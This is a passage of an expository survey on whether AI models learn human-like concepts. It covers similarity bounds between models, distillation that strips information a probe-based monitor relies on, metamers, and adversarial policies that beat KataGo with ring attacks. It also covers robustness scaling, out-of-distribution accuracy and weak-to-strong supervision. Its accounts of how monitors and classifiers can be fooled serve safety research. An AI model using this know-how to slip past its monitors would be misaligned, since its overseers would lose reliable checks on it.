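The 2025 paper also defines a distance between models' output probabilities that does limit how different their representations can be. This distance uses the logarithms of the probabilities, so differences between unlikely outputs count. If the distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of values in each representation, so the guarantee gets weaker as M grows.

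A follow-up paper uses a simpler measure. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits directly:

(logit distance)² = average over inputs of Σ (logit in A − logit in B)²

For the cat picture, model A's logits are 10 for cat, 0 for dog, −10 for car and 0 for bus. Model B's logits are the same, except that the values for dog and car are swapped. The squared distance between them is 10² + 10² = 200, so the models are about 14 apart by a measure that weights unlikely outputs as much as likely ones.

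The main theorem uses the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if two models' representations are linear transformations of each other:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (logit distance)² / (m · μ)

Here m is the number of values in the representation. The representation can vary the logits in m directions, and μ is the variance of the logits in the direction where they vary least. If one of these directions encodes only a rare distinction, μ may be very small, and the guarantee then requires an extremely small logit distance.

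A second theorem deals with individual concepts. If a linear probe can read a concept exactly from model A, the error of the best probe on model B, measured as a KL divergence, is at most

½ · a² · (logit distance)²

where a measures how large the weights must be to compute the concept from model A's logits. If a concept strongly affects what the model outputs, small weights are enough and the guarantee is strong. The guarantee can be almost worthless for a concept that the model represents but that hardly affects its ordinary outputs. A model's assessment of a risk could be of this kind if the risk rarely changes which word comes next.

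Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference between the two measures using distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The teacher learned to recognize 33 classes of birds and one attribute of each picture, such as the colour of the bird's crest. The students learned from the teacher's outputs for the bird classes. The researchers then fitted linear probes to predict the attribute, which guessing would get right about 3% of the time.

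| Model | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of attribute probe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained to minimize KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% |

The student trained on KL divergence classified birds slightly better than its teacher but lost almost all the information about the attribute that the probe could detect. A company that built a probe-based monitor for a large model and then distilled the model could likewise lose the information the monitor relies on, even if the smaller model gave the same answers on every ordinary test. However, the experiment examined only the last representation before the output, which had just ten values, so information about the attribute might have survived in earlier layers.

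The 2026 paper also shows that KL divergence limits the logit distance if both models give every output a probability of at least some τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ 4 (log τ)² / τ · KL

Researchers can check the value of τ on the inputs they test, but the limit is too weak to be useful. In the four-output example, τ is about 2 in a billion, so the formula only guarantees that the squared distance is below about 350 million, when it is actually 200. For a language model with 50,000 possible outputs, τ can't exceed 1 in 50,000. Even at that maximum, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 to guarantee a squared logit distance below 1.

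The theorems also require the model to have more possible outputs than its representation has values, which is usually true of language models. The two main theorems mostly compare models whose representations have equal width. Nielsen and colleagues had not yet tested logit-based distillation on language models. They warn that a student model might also copy noise, since a teacher's logits for unlikely outputs aren't always meaningful.

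The main limitation for rare inputs is that the logit distance is itself an average over inputs. If two models had a squared difference of 200 on 100 inputs out of a million and agreed perfectly on the rest, the squared distance would be only 0.02. The factor B applies here too, so the average squared difference under a new distribution Q could be up to B times as large as under P.

### Similar representations and similar function

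Safety usually depends on whether two systems can support the same judgments, rather than on whether their representations have the same geometry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines both kinds of similarity in terms of information. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the answer that the other lacks, and representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks.

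They prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input. If two representations contain the same information about a text, they contain the same information about anything the text determines, including whether it describes a harmful plan. More generally, similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it. For example, if two representations contain the same information about which of 33 kinds of harm a text describes, including "none", they contain the same information about whether it describes any harm.

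The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because two models that do the same task can get a low similarity score if they discard different irrelevant details. Duplicated units can also lower a score. In an example from Yamins and Nayebi, two networks compute the same function from two features, but their CKA is only about 0.2 because one has ten copies of the first feature and the other has ten copies of the second.

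Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity when two representations are perfectly equivalent, meaning that no information is missing. A high score such as a CKA of 0.99 doesn't meet that condition, and the missing information may be what identifies a rare kind of harm.

Researchers can test functional similarity by stitching, which means training a small translator that feeds one model's representation into the later layers of another and checking how much accuracy the combined model loses. Almudévar and Ortega show that stitching must work in both directions, because a representation with more information can replace one with less, but not the reverse. They score similarity by the worse of the two directions. Since accuracy is also an average, a stitched model could keep 99.99% of the original accuracy and still fail on every rare input of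 one kind.

Two models can also have the same information but use it differently. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that two tasks can have identical representations (a CKA of 1) but zero alignment in the part of the network that turns representations into outputs. Two chatbots could therefore represent the harm in a request identically, while one refuses and the other complies.

### Assumptions that would extend the guarantee

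Yamins and Nayebi state in an appendix that a CKA score from a finite sample shows only how similar the representations are on that sample, unless the sample is "determining", meaning that agreement on it forces agreement across the whole range of inputs. Two points are enough for straight lines, because lines that agree at two points agree everywhere. Large networks are much more flexible. Many consist of a huge number of flat pieces joined together, and a piece that covers 1 input in 100,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of the 1,024 sampled items. No practical test shows that a sample determines a large network's behaviour.

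According to the same appendix, two networks are also guaranteed to match on every input if they match perfectly across the whole distribution, every region of the input range has some probability, and their representations change continuously. Ordinary networks are continuous, but a sample can't show that the match across the whole distribution is perfect. If the match is only very good, continuous networks can still disagree sharply in a small region around a rare input.

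A limit on how quickly disagreement can change would rule out very narrow peaks, but a sample could still miss wider ones when each input contains many numbers. Suppose each input consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, all inputs are equally likely, and disagreement runs from 0 to 1. Suppose also that changing every number by up to 0.01 changes the disagreement by at most 0.1. If two models disagree completely at some point well inside this range, they must disagree by at least one half throughout a surrounding region with sides of length 0.1. With two numbers per input, that region contains 1% of all inputs, so a moderately large sample would probably reveal it. With ten numbers, it contains one input in ten billion, and it would be far smaller for even a small photograph, which has thousands of numbers.

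Smoothness is also a poor assumption for human concepts of value. In a description of an operation, changing one word, from "after the patient agreed" to "before the patient agreed", can turn treatment into assault. A smooth model would wrongly treat the two descriptions similarly because their wording is similar.

The most practical option is to test on inputs drawn directly from Q, the distribution that matters, if testers can do so. B is then 1, and about 300 random inputs without a disagreement show with 95% confidence that the concepts disagree on at most 1% of Q. If testers drew from P instead and B were 1,000, they would need about 300,000 inputs. Testing on Q requires people to know in advance which situations the system will meet, and to judge them correctly. If the system then searches through inputs from Q for a plan that scores well, it will shift the distribution again.

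## Deliberate searches for inputs where concepts differ

When testers can't randomly sample inputs from the situations that matter, they can search for inputs where the concepts differ. The search starts from an arbitrary input, calculates which small changes would increase the difference, makes them, and repeats. Within a few hundred steps, it can reach an input that random sampling would almost never produce.

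Searching for inputs where two concepts differ is a harder test than sampling ordinary inputs, which rarely separate the right concept from a nearly right one. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a classifier that tells pets from wild animals by the traces that different cameras leave in photos. Owners photograph pets with their phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the classifier would do well on any test that used photos from the same collection. It could even beat a classifier that, like people, relied on the animals themselves.

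A successful search proves that the concepts disagree on some input, but not how often they would disagree in ordinary use. A failed search is less conclusive, since a better method might have found a disagreement.

### Images on which two models disagree

Golan and colleagues took pairs of models that recognize handwritten digits and looked for images that model A would read as one digit and model B as another. For the digits 7 and 3, they scored each image by

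score = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7. The score is high only if both models are confident and contradict each other. At least one of them must then be wrong, whatever people see in the image, so the search itself needs no human judgments.

Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 such images and 100 ordinary ones. When both models were standard classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people, although each model confidently detected a digit. A classifier that had also trained on pictures without digits made the same mistake. The model that matched people best over the whole set was one that learns what each digit looks like, rather than only how to tell digits apart. On the ordinary digits alone, however, standard classifiers matched people better than that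 model did, so a test using only ordinary digits would have favoured models that matched people less well over the whole set.

Golan and colleagues repeated the experiment with small colour photographs, seven models and 60 people. In both experiments, every model predicted a person's answers less well than the other participants' average answer did.

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) extended the method to language. It used pairs of sentences for which two language models gave opposite answers about which sentence was more probable, and people then judged which one was. The researchers could build such pairs for every common class of language model at the time. These models are all old now, so the results are useful mainly for showing that models can look equally human on ordinary inputs and differ sharply on others.

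### Inputs that a network treats as equivalent

If a network's representation captures the human concept "dog", then for any two inputs with the same representation, either both should look like dogs or neither should. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* by building metamers, which in perception research are different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart.

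The researchers gave a network a natural image and recorded its activations (the numbers it computes) at one stage. Then they adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. The resulting image is called a metamer. The network's later stages depend only on earlier ones, so their activations nearly matched too, and the network put both images in the same class. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

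People recognized most metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the original pictures. Their accuracy on metamers from the last stages fell almost to the 1 in 16 expected from guessing, and many of those images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision models, including five trained on larger datasets. Vision models trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech models. A probe on one of these late stages would give almost the same reading for the noise as for the dog, however well it worked on photographs.

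Adversarial training means training a network on inputs with small changes designed to mislead it, paired with the correct labels. Every version that Feather and colleagues tried on vision models made metamers easier for people to recognize, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, metamers from late stages were harder to recognize than natural images.

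Resistance to attack and recognizable metamers are also different properties. A model resists attack if it gives the same answer to inputs that look the same to people. Metamers are inputs that are the same to the model, and they are recognizable if they also look alike to people. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation between the two properties was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as silhouettes and line drawings, did not predict recognizable metamers either.

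The most encouraging result came from showing one model's metamers to other models. The other models mostly failed to recognize late-stage metamers from standard networks, and their success closely tracked people's. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from quirks of individual networks. This fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that people can interpret widely shared dimensions more easily than idiosyncratic ones. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matches an image to the late layers of several networks at once, which can produce natural-looking images that people recognize. What several models share thus seems closer to human concepts than what any one of them has learned, but developers usually deploy a single model.

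Nobody can yet build metamers for people, so we can't rule out that people have quirks too. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks explain the results, because changes to training and architecture reduced the quirks in networks. They also warn that passing the test proves little, since a network that just copied its input would pass. Images that look like noise seldom turn up in ordinary use, so such errors could be very rare there.

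### A blind spot in Go programs

The board game Go provides a case where every input is legal and the rules determine the right answer. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, so good play depends on judging which groups are "alive", meaning safe from capture.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, like AlphaZero, and was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters, and during games it could only place stones or pass.

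Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo used. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule about passing, and that adversary then lost all of 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different flaw. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This also worked against the original program:

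| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. It still lost most games to the adversary when it searched 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet human amateurs can beat the adversary. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones.

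KataGo's concept of a living group agrees with the correct one in nearly all games but fails for certain ring-shaped groups. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting this flaw. Finding the flaw took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. A Go expert on the team then learned to exploit it by studying game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which would make a human professional almost certain to win.

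So an input that is extremely rare in ordinary use can become common once an opponent benefits from it. A planning system's own search could also make such inputs common, although the Go experiments did not test that.

### Attempts to repair the programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions based on the ring attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network searching only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 positions per move.

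In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary that won 65% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, which again searched 4,096 positions per move. A second won 91% at 512 positions with an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples from both adversaries to its training. Another adversary then won 56% of games against a May 2024 network that searched 65,536 positions per move, this time with a larger, oblong ring.

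In case the training had included too few kinds of attack, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's training games played against the latest adversary. With 256 positions searched per move, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against. But the last adversary still won 42% of games against the final defender, even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also trained a separate adversary that never played the intermediate defenders, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. It won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the repeated training did make the program harder to beat when it searched more.

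KataGo's convolutional network evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that it learned a local test of whether a group is alive, and that this test fails for large groups. To check this, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, which is not restricted to small neighbourhoods. They estimated that it reached top human level when searching 32,768 positions per move. With twice that much search, it still lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter positions that expose its blind spots.

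The adversaries' rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. People consider these differences minor and handle all the rings about equally easily, but what KataGo learned about one ring did not transfer smoothly to the next. After thousands of examples, its concept seems closer to a collection of particular dangerous rings than to the general idea. I think this weakens the hope that a capable system must learn a concept in its general form because the concept is simple and useful.

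A Go program's training is much narrower than a language model's, though, and includes no human explanations of the game. Training against a varied population of opponents might also work better, and later versions of KataGo may have fewer weaknesses than the May 2024 network.

### Changes that also affect people

Adversarial changes to images, like the one that makes a classifier label an apple as a toaster, are the best-known sign that models and people perceive images differently. But Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report, in a 2023 paper that Tseng and colleagues cite, that subtle adversarial changes influence both human and machine perception. This suggests that people and models differ less than the apple example implies, but they still differ, because an influence on human perception can be much weaker than a confident mistake.

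Better training can also make a model's errors easier to understand. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes work by Fort and colleagues on classifiers that process each picture at several resolutions and must give consistent answers. An attack that makes such a classifier label a cloud as a mountain adds a dark outline and uses the cloud's white areas as snow. An attack that turns an elephant into a dinosaur colours the elephant green and adds spikes. People can see why these changes make the new label more plausible. Golan and colleagues found something similar in the digit experiment when they paired one adversarially trained classifier with other classifiers. The images on which each pair disagreed contained traces of digits that people could recognize, and people tended to agree with the adversarially trained classifier.

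These results support the view that models can learn human-like visual concepts. They also suggest that this may depend on particular choices of architecture or training.

### Whether larger models are harder to fool

Recent studies disagree about how much size helps, partly because they use different kinds of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a clear benefit for vision models. Its fitted trend is

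attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

so a model with ten times as many parameters has an attack success rate about 13 percentage points lower. The rate was close to 50% for some small models and below 15% for the largest version of DINOv2. But this average covers random disturbances, masks and standard collections of altered images, rather than only inputs that a search had tailored to each model. It is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar pictures than about the worst case.

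Language models show a weaker pattern. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), larger models without special safety training were only sometimes harder to attack. Size helped more with adversarial training, as larger models learned from fewer examples and often generalized better to a new kind of attack. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker still gained, but its advantage shrank as models grew.

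*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) calls the effect of model size on robustness weak and the gains from adversarial training largely specific to the attacks used in training. It explains these attacks by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. A larger network has more dimensions but also learns more features, so the interference may not disappear. This explanation is still a conjecture for attacks on the most advanced models.

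Two papers also found that scale alone was not enough to make models robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and an attack that inserts sentences succeeded more often as the models grew. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a larger model isn't always more robust. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that large-scale adversarial training on pictures and text together mattered more than scale in vision training alone. Under strong attack, models built this way answered questions about pictures 11.7% more accurately on average than models that simply plugged in a more robust vision component.

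Larger models often do better, and size helps more when training also targets the weakness. None of these results shows that errors disappear in the worst case, and lower attack success at a fixed level of effort doesn't show what a stronger search would find.

### Errors that models share

An input that misleads one model often misleads others. The ring adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without further training. These rates are low, but surprising for a player that loses to amateurs. People who learned the strategy also beat the programs FineArt and Sai. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer, which had a different architecture and was trained only on its own games.

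*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks on a model's internal representations can transfer to another model when the two models' representations have very similar geometry, as measured by CKA and a related score. If the Platonic representation hypothesis is right, the same attack might therefore work on many models. But misleading images often fail to transfer between models that combine vision and language, apparently because those models represent images too differently. The paper notes that no one has proved that these similarity scores are enough to predict transfer.

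Models can therefore converge on mistakes as well as on sound concepts. Matching an image to several networks can filter out the quirks of each, but not an error they all make. Searching for inputs on which two models disagree has the same limitation, because it misses any input that fools both in the same way. Several Go programs misjudged rings in the same way, so agreement among them was no evidence that a ring was safe. People, by contrast, can easily teach a novice how to defend one.

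## Accuracy on unfamiliar data as models grow

Researchers build adversarial images and Go positions to expose a model's flaws, but most unfamiliar inputs arise without anyone trying to fool the model. For example, a hospital may change how it stains tissue samples, or an engineer may propose a type of plant that nobody has built. In these cases, how well a model's concepts hold up depends on how the new inputs differ from the training data.

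The mildest change from the training data is a new example of a familiar kind, such as a deer photographed by a camera in a new location. A new combination of familiar parts is usually harder. A model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats might not recognize a sketch of a dog. Other inputs lie outside the range of training, such as a hydrogen compound for a model trained only on materials without hydrogen. For a chatbot, the plan for a chemical plant that would poison a town's water is probably a new combination, since its training text covers both chemical plants and poisoned water. All three kinds of change can occur when probes move from easy cases to hard ones or when reward models score unusual text.

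### Accuracy on the line

For new examples of a familiar kind, there is a regularity that favours the optimists. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models both on data from the same source as their training and on data from a different source. Existing theory only limited how far apart the two accuracies could be, much as the factor B limits disagreement under a new distribution. Two models with the same ordinary accuracy could therefore have done very differently on the new data. In practice, most of the comparisons gave nearly straight lines:

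z(accuracy on new data) ≈ a · z(ordinary accuracy) + b

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with z(50%) = 0 and z(95%) ≈ 1.64. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a gain from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. In the table, a fit of 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | New data | Models | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
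| CIFAR-10 photographs | A new set collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A new set collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after earlier training on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

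Models trained for longer, built with different designs or given more data from the same source still fell on the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on the new data. So if larger models have higher ordinary accuracy, they should also do better on the new data.

A model can lie on the line without having human-like concepts, though. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which just copy the label of the most similar training picture, followed the same line as deep networks on the CIFAR-10 data. People do about equally well on CIFAR-10 and its re-creations, whereas models do worse on the re-creations. Models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy, but still lost some. Models therefore seem sensitive to differences that hardly affect people.

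The line also relates average accuracies, which can hide differences between subjects. In *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), a misinformation detector with an average accuracy of 88.65% reached 97.37% on military topics but 75.00% on science. Two other detectors had almost identical averages, but their accuracy on their worst subjects differed by 2.7 percentage points.

### When the line weakens or reverses

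Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why the line appears. Two classes of input form two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. In the new data, the distance between the clouds' centres changes by a factor α and their width by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

z(accuracy on new data) ≈ (α/γ) · z(ordinary accuracy)

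With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy gets about 87.5% on the new data, and one with 99% gets about 95%. The random movement has little effect when d is large, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on.

This argument fails if the movement depends on the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can move the clouds in the direction that lowers its accuracy most, so two classifiers with equal ordinary accuracy can differ widely under attack. For the same reason, the line is weak evidence that a plan is harmless when a system found it by searching for plans that its own concepts rate as harmless.

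The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can also weaken when no one is trying to fool the models. When Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, the line's fit was 0.93 if the noise varied in the same pattern as the pictures, but 0.44 if it was equally strong in every direction. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides of breast tissue scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The hospitals differed mostly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Training on heavily altered copies of the slides reduced this spread but did not remove it.

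Sometimes the relationship reverses, and models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this with several datasets. They point out that researchers often select models by ordinary accuracy, which in these cases discards the most robust models and hides the reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause the reversal. For example, a model can use irrelevant details to fit wrong labels, and those details may then mislead it on new data.

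Learning a shortcut can make a model more accurate on familiar data but less accurate on unfamiliar data. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment on recognizing buses and trucks. When the researchers strengthened the link between colour and type of vehicle, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but it fell by 21% on a test without that link. If harmful requests in the training data nearly always sound harmful, more training on them could improve a monitor's ordinary accuracy while making it worse at spotting a harmful plan written in dry prose.

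### Web-scale data and the resemblance between training and test

CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of web pictures, does much better than models trained only on ImageNet photographs at recognizing sketches of the same objects. This may be partly because its training data also contain sketches. In LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, researchers found near-copies of 3.1% of the sketches in a standard test, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet.

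Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed these matches and trained CLIP again. For each test sketch, they deleted every training picture that resembled it more than any ImageNet picture did. They removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures, and accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would have scored roughly 14%. Close matches to individual test pictures therefore explained little of CLIP's advantage.

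Many other drawings remained in the training data. For instance, a sketch of a dog might be gone while sketches of cats were still there. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that one of the pruned collections still contained around 11 million or more drawings, paintings and similar pictures. The paper distinguishes sample contamination, in which the training data includes copies of test items, from domain contamination, in which it includes other items of the same kind. The earlier experiment had dealt only with sample contamination.

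To deal with the second, they labelled thousands of pictures by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from drawings and other renditions, and used it to extract 57 million photographs. They then compared CLIP models trained on three collections of equal size.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
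| Random sample of the web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP's skill with drawings thus came largely from training on drawings. Some of what the models learned from photographs carried over, since 17.8% is far above guessing, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But the gap did not close as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures. On most tests with renditions, the photograph-only models stayed at around 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on equal-sized web samples. The researchers expect the gap to persist at larger scales, but this is a conjecture because they tested only one small version of CLIP.

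### Interpolation and extrapolation in materials science

Researchers can more easily remove a whole kind of input from training in materials science, because they know which elements each material contains. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* that most supposedly difficult tests in their field measure interpolation (prediction within the region that the training data cover) rather than extrapolation beyond it.

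Their 2024 preprint describes more than 700 tasks. In a typical one, a model learns from all materials that lack a certain element, then predicts the formation energy of materials that contain it. Formation energy is the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, a neural network designed for crystals scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, while a much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%.

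Li and colleagues investigated why such tests were easy by compressing the materials' representations to two dimensions and estimating how densely training materials surrounded each test material. About 76% of magnesium compounds lay in well-covered regions even though training had included no magnesium. When oxygen was left out instead, 87% of its compounds lay outside those regions. The score was close to 0 for those compounds and above 0.9 for the few inside. Another test used materials with five or more elements after training on simpler ones. The covered region included 92% of these test materials, though earlier work had presented success on them as an emergent ability of large models.

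Whether a new case requires extrapolation depends on how a model represents its inputs. Most of the models described each element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, so an unseen element often fell between familiar ones. A language model that treated each element's symbol as a word did worst on most of the missing-element tests, though its accuracy on ordinary tests was good. This somewhat supports the optimistic argument, because a model that represents the right underlying properties can treat many new cases as mixtures of old ones.

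More training data improved predictions only for materials within the range that the data covered. For materials with five or more elements, errors fell steadily as the training set grew. For hydrogen compounds, the error in one database rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials, because the model increasingly overestimated their energies. Adding more data without fluorine also made predictions for fluorine compounds worse. The models' ranking on ordinary tests did not hold for the hardest elements, where a simple decision-tree method with lower accuracy on those tests was among the best.

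The neural network's predictions for hydrogen compounds still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, so they could help to rank materials, and a simple correction might remove much of the bias. Better methods can also help with extrapolation. Segal and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns*, used analogies between known and new materials to predict property values above the training range, and tripled the share of materials with such values that they correctly identified.

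These were small, specialized models, so their results are weak evidence about a frontier chatbot. The method of checking coverage also has a weakness for oversight, because it relies on the model's own representations or on descriptions that researchers chose. If a chatbot represents a plan that would poison a town much as it represents ordinary engineering plans, the plan will seem well covered even though the concept of harm fails on it.

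### Language models and problems absent from training

To test language models on unfamiliar data, researchers have written new problems, removed a concept from the training data, or stopped the data at a certain date. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) used problems about finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. The models scored 100% on a familiar problem, but all of them failed a similar one that was absent from public problem sets. It combined a rule about the positions of symbols with a rule about their order, and the models could handle simpler rules about position. This suggests that models may handle the parts of a problem but fail when the parts are combined in a new way. These failures occurred under direct prompting, and other prompts or newer models may succeed.

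*Nothing from Something* (2026) trained models based on GPT-2, a 2019 design, on arithmetic without zero, then tested them on problems that required it. The models struggled to postulate zero even in simple cases, but earlier training on ordinary language helped. That benefit hints that much larger models might do better.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) runs a similar test on a larger scale with historical text, comparing how well models predict text from before and after their training data end. It measures this in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. A model with 7 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff scored 1.235 on text from before the cutoff and 1.604 on later text, an increase of 30%. Across all the models, the increase ranged from 19% to 42%. There was no sign that larger models had smaller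 increases, although their cutoffs also differed. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because later text contains names and events that a model could not predict however well it grasped concepts.

A more direct test would ask such a model about harms that did not exist before its cutoff. Researchers could explain what a computer is and then ask whether it would be wrong to erase a hospital's records with a virus. If the model judged many such cases as people do, and the old texts it was trained on contained no modern notes, its concept of harm would have extended to things its training data could not have described.

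### Tests of novelty when the training data are secret

Outsiders usually can't search the training data of the leading models, let alone remove a domain and retrain. Keeping a test private rules out copies of its questions in the training data, but the CLIP experiments show why that isn't enough, since the data may include millions of items of the same kind. Testing on material newer than the training data has the same weakness. For example, a model tested on last week's news may have been trained on thousands of similar stories.

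Anyone claiming novelty should therefore specify whether the item, the combination or the whole domain is new, and give evidence. Testers can search large public collections for similar material, although finding none doesn't prove that a private collection lacks it. They can also try a much simpler method on the test, such as copying the answer to the most similar public question. If that method does well, the test probably measures interpolation, as many of the missing-element tests do. Invented rules or fictional technologies help ensure that a combination is new, but people must still agree on the right answers.

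Getting stronger evidence would require the developer's help. The developer could let independent researchers search its training data without making the data public. It could also train two smaller models, leaving material on a chosen subject out of one model's training data, and compare their judgments on that subject. A small gap would be good evidence that the concept carries over, at least in models of that size, while a large one would suggest that the full-size model's success also depends on having seen such material.

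## Strong models trained on weaker supervisors' labels

In the tests described so far, researchers knew the right answers even when the data were unfamiliar to the model, but people who supervise a very capable system may not. If a future system writes a million lines of complicated code, its supervisors may label some dangerous code as safe and then train the system on those labels. The system might learn the concept of safety they had in mind or just what code looks safe to people.

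In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) proposed a way to use existing models to study how humans might supervise stronger future systems. A small, weak model stands in for the human supervisors, and a large, strong model stands in for the future system. The weak model labels the training data, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the strong model becomes more accurate than its supervisor. The paper started this line of research, and later studies have kept its basic design.

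### The experiment and its score

The experiment needs three models. Researchers first fine-tune the weak model (train it further) on correct labels for some task, and have it label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tune the strong model on these weak labels, which makes it the student. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels to find the ceiling, the accuracy that the student could have reached with a perfect teacher. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

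PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

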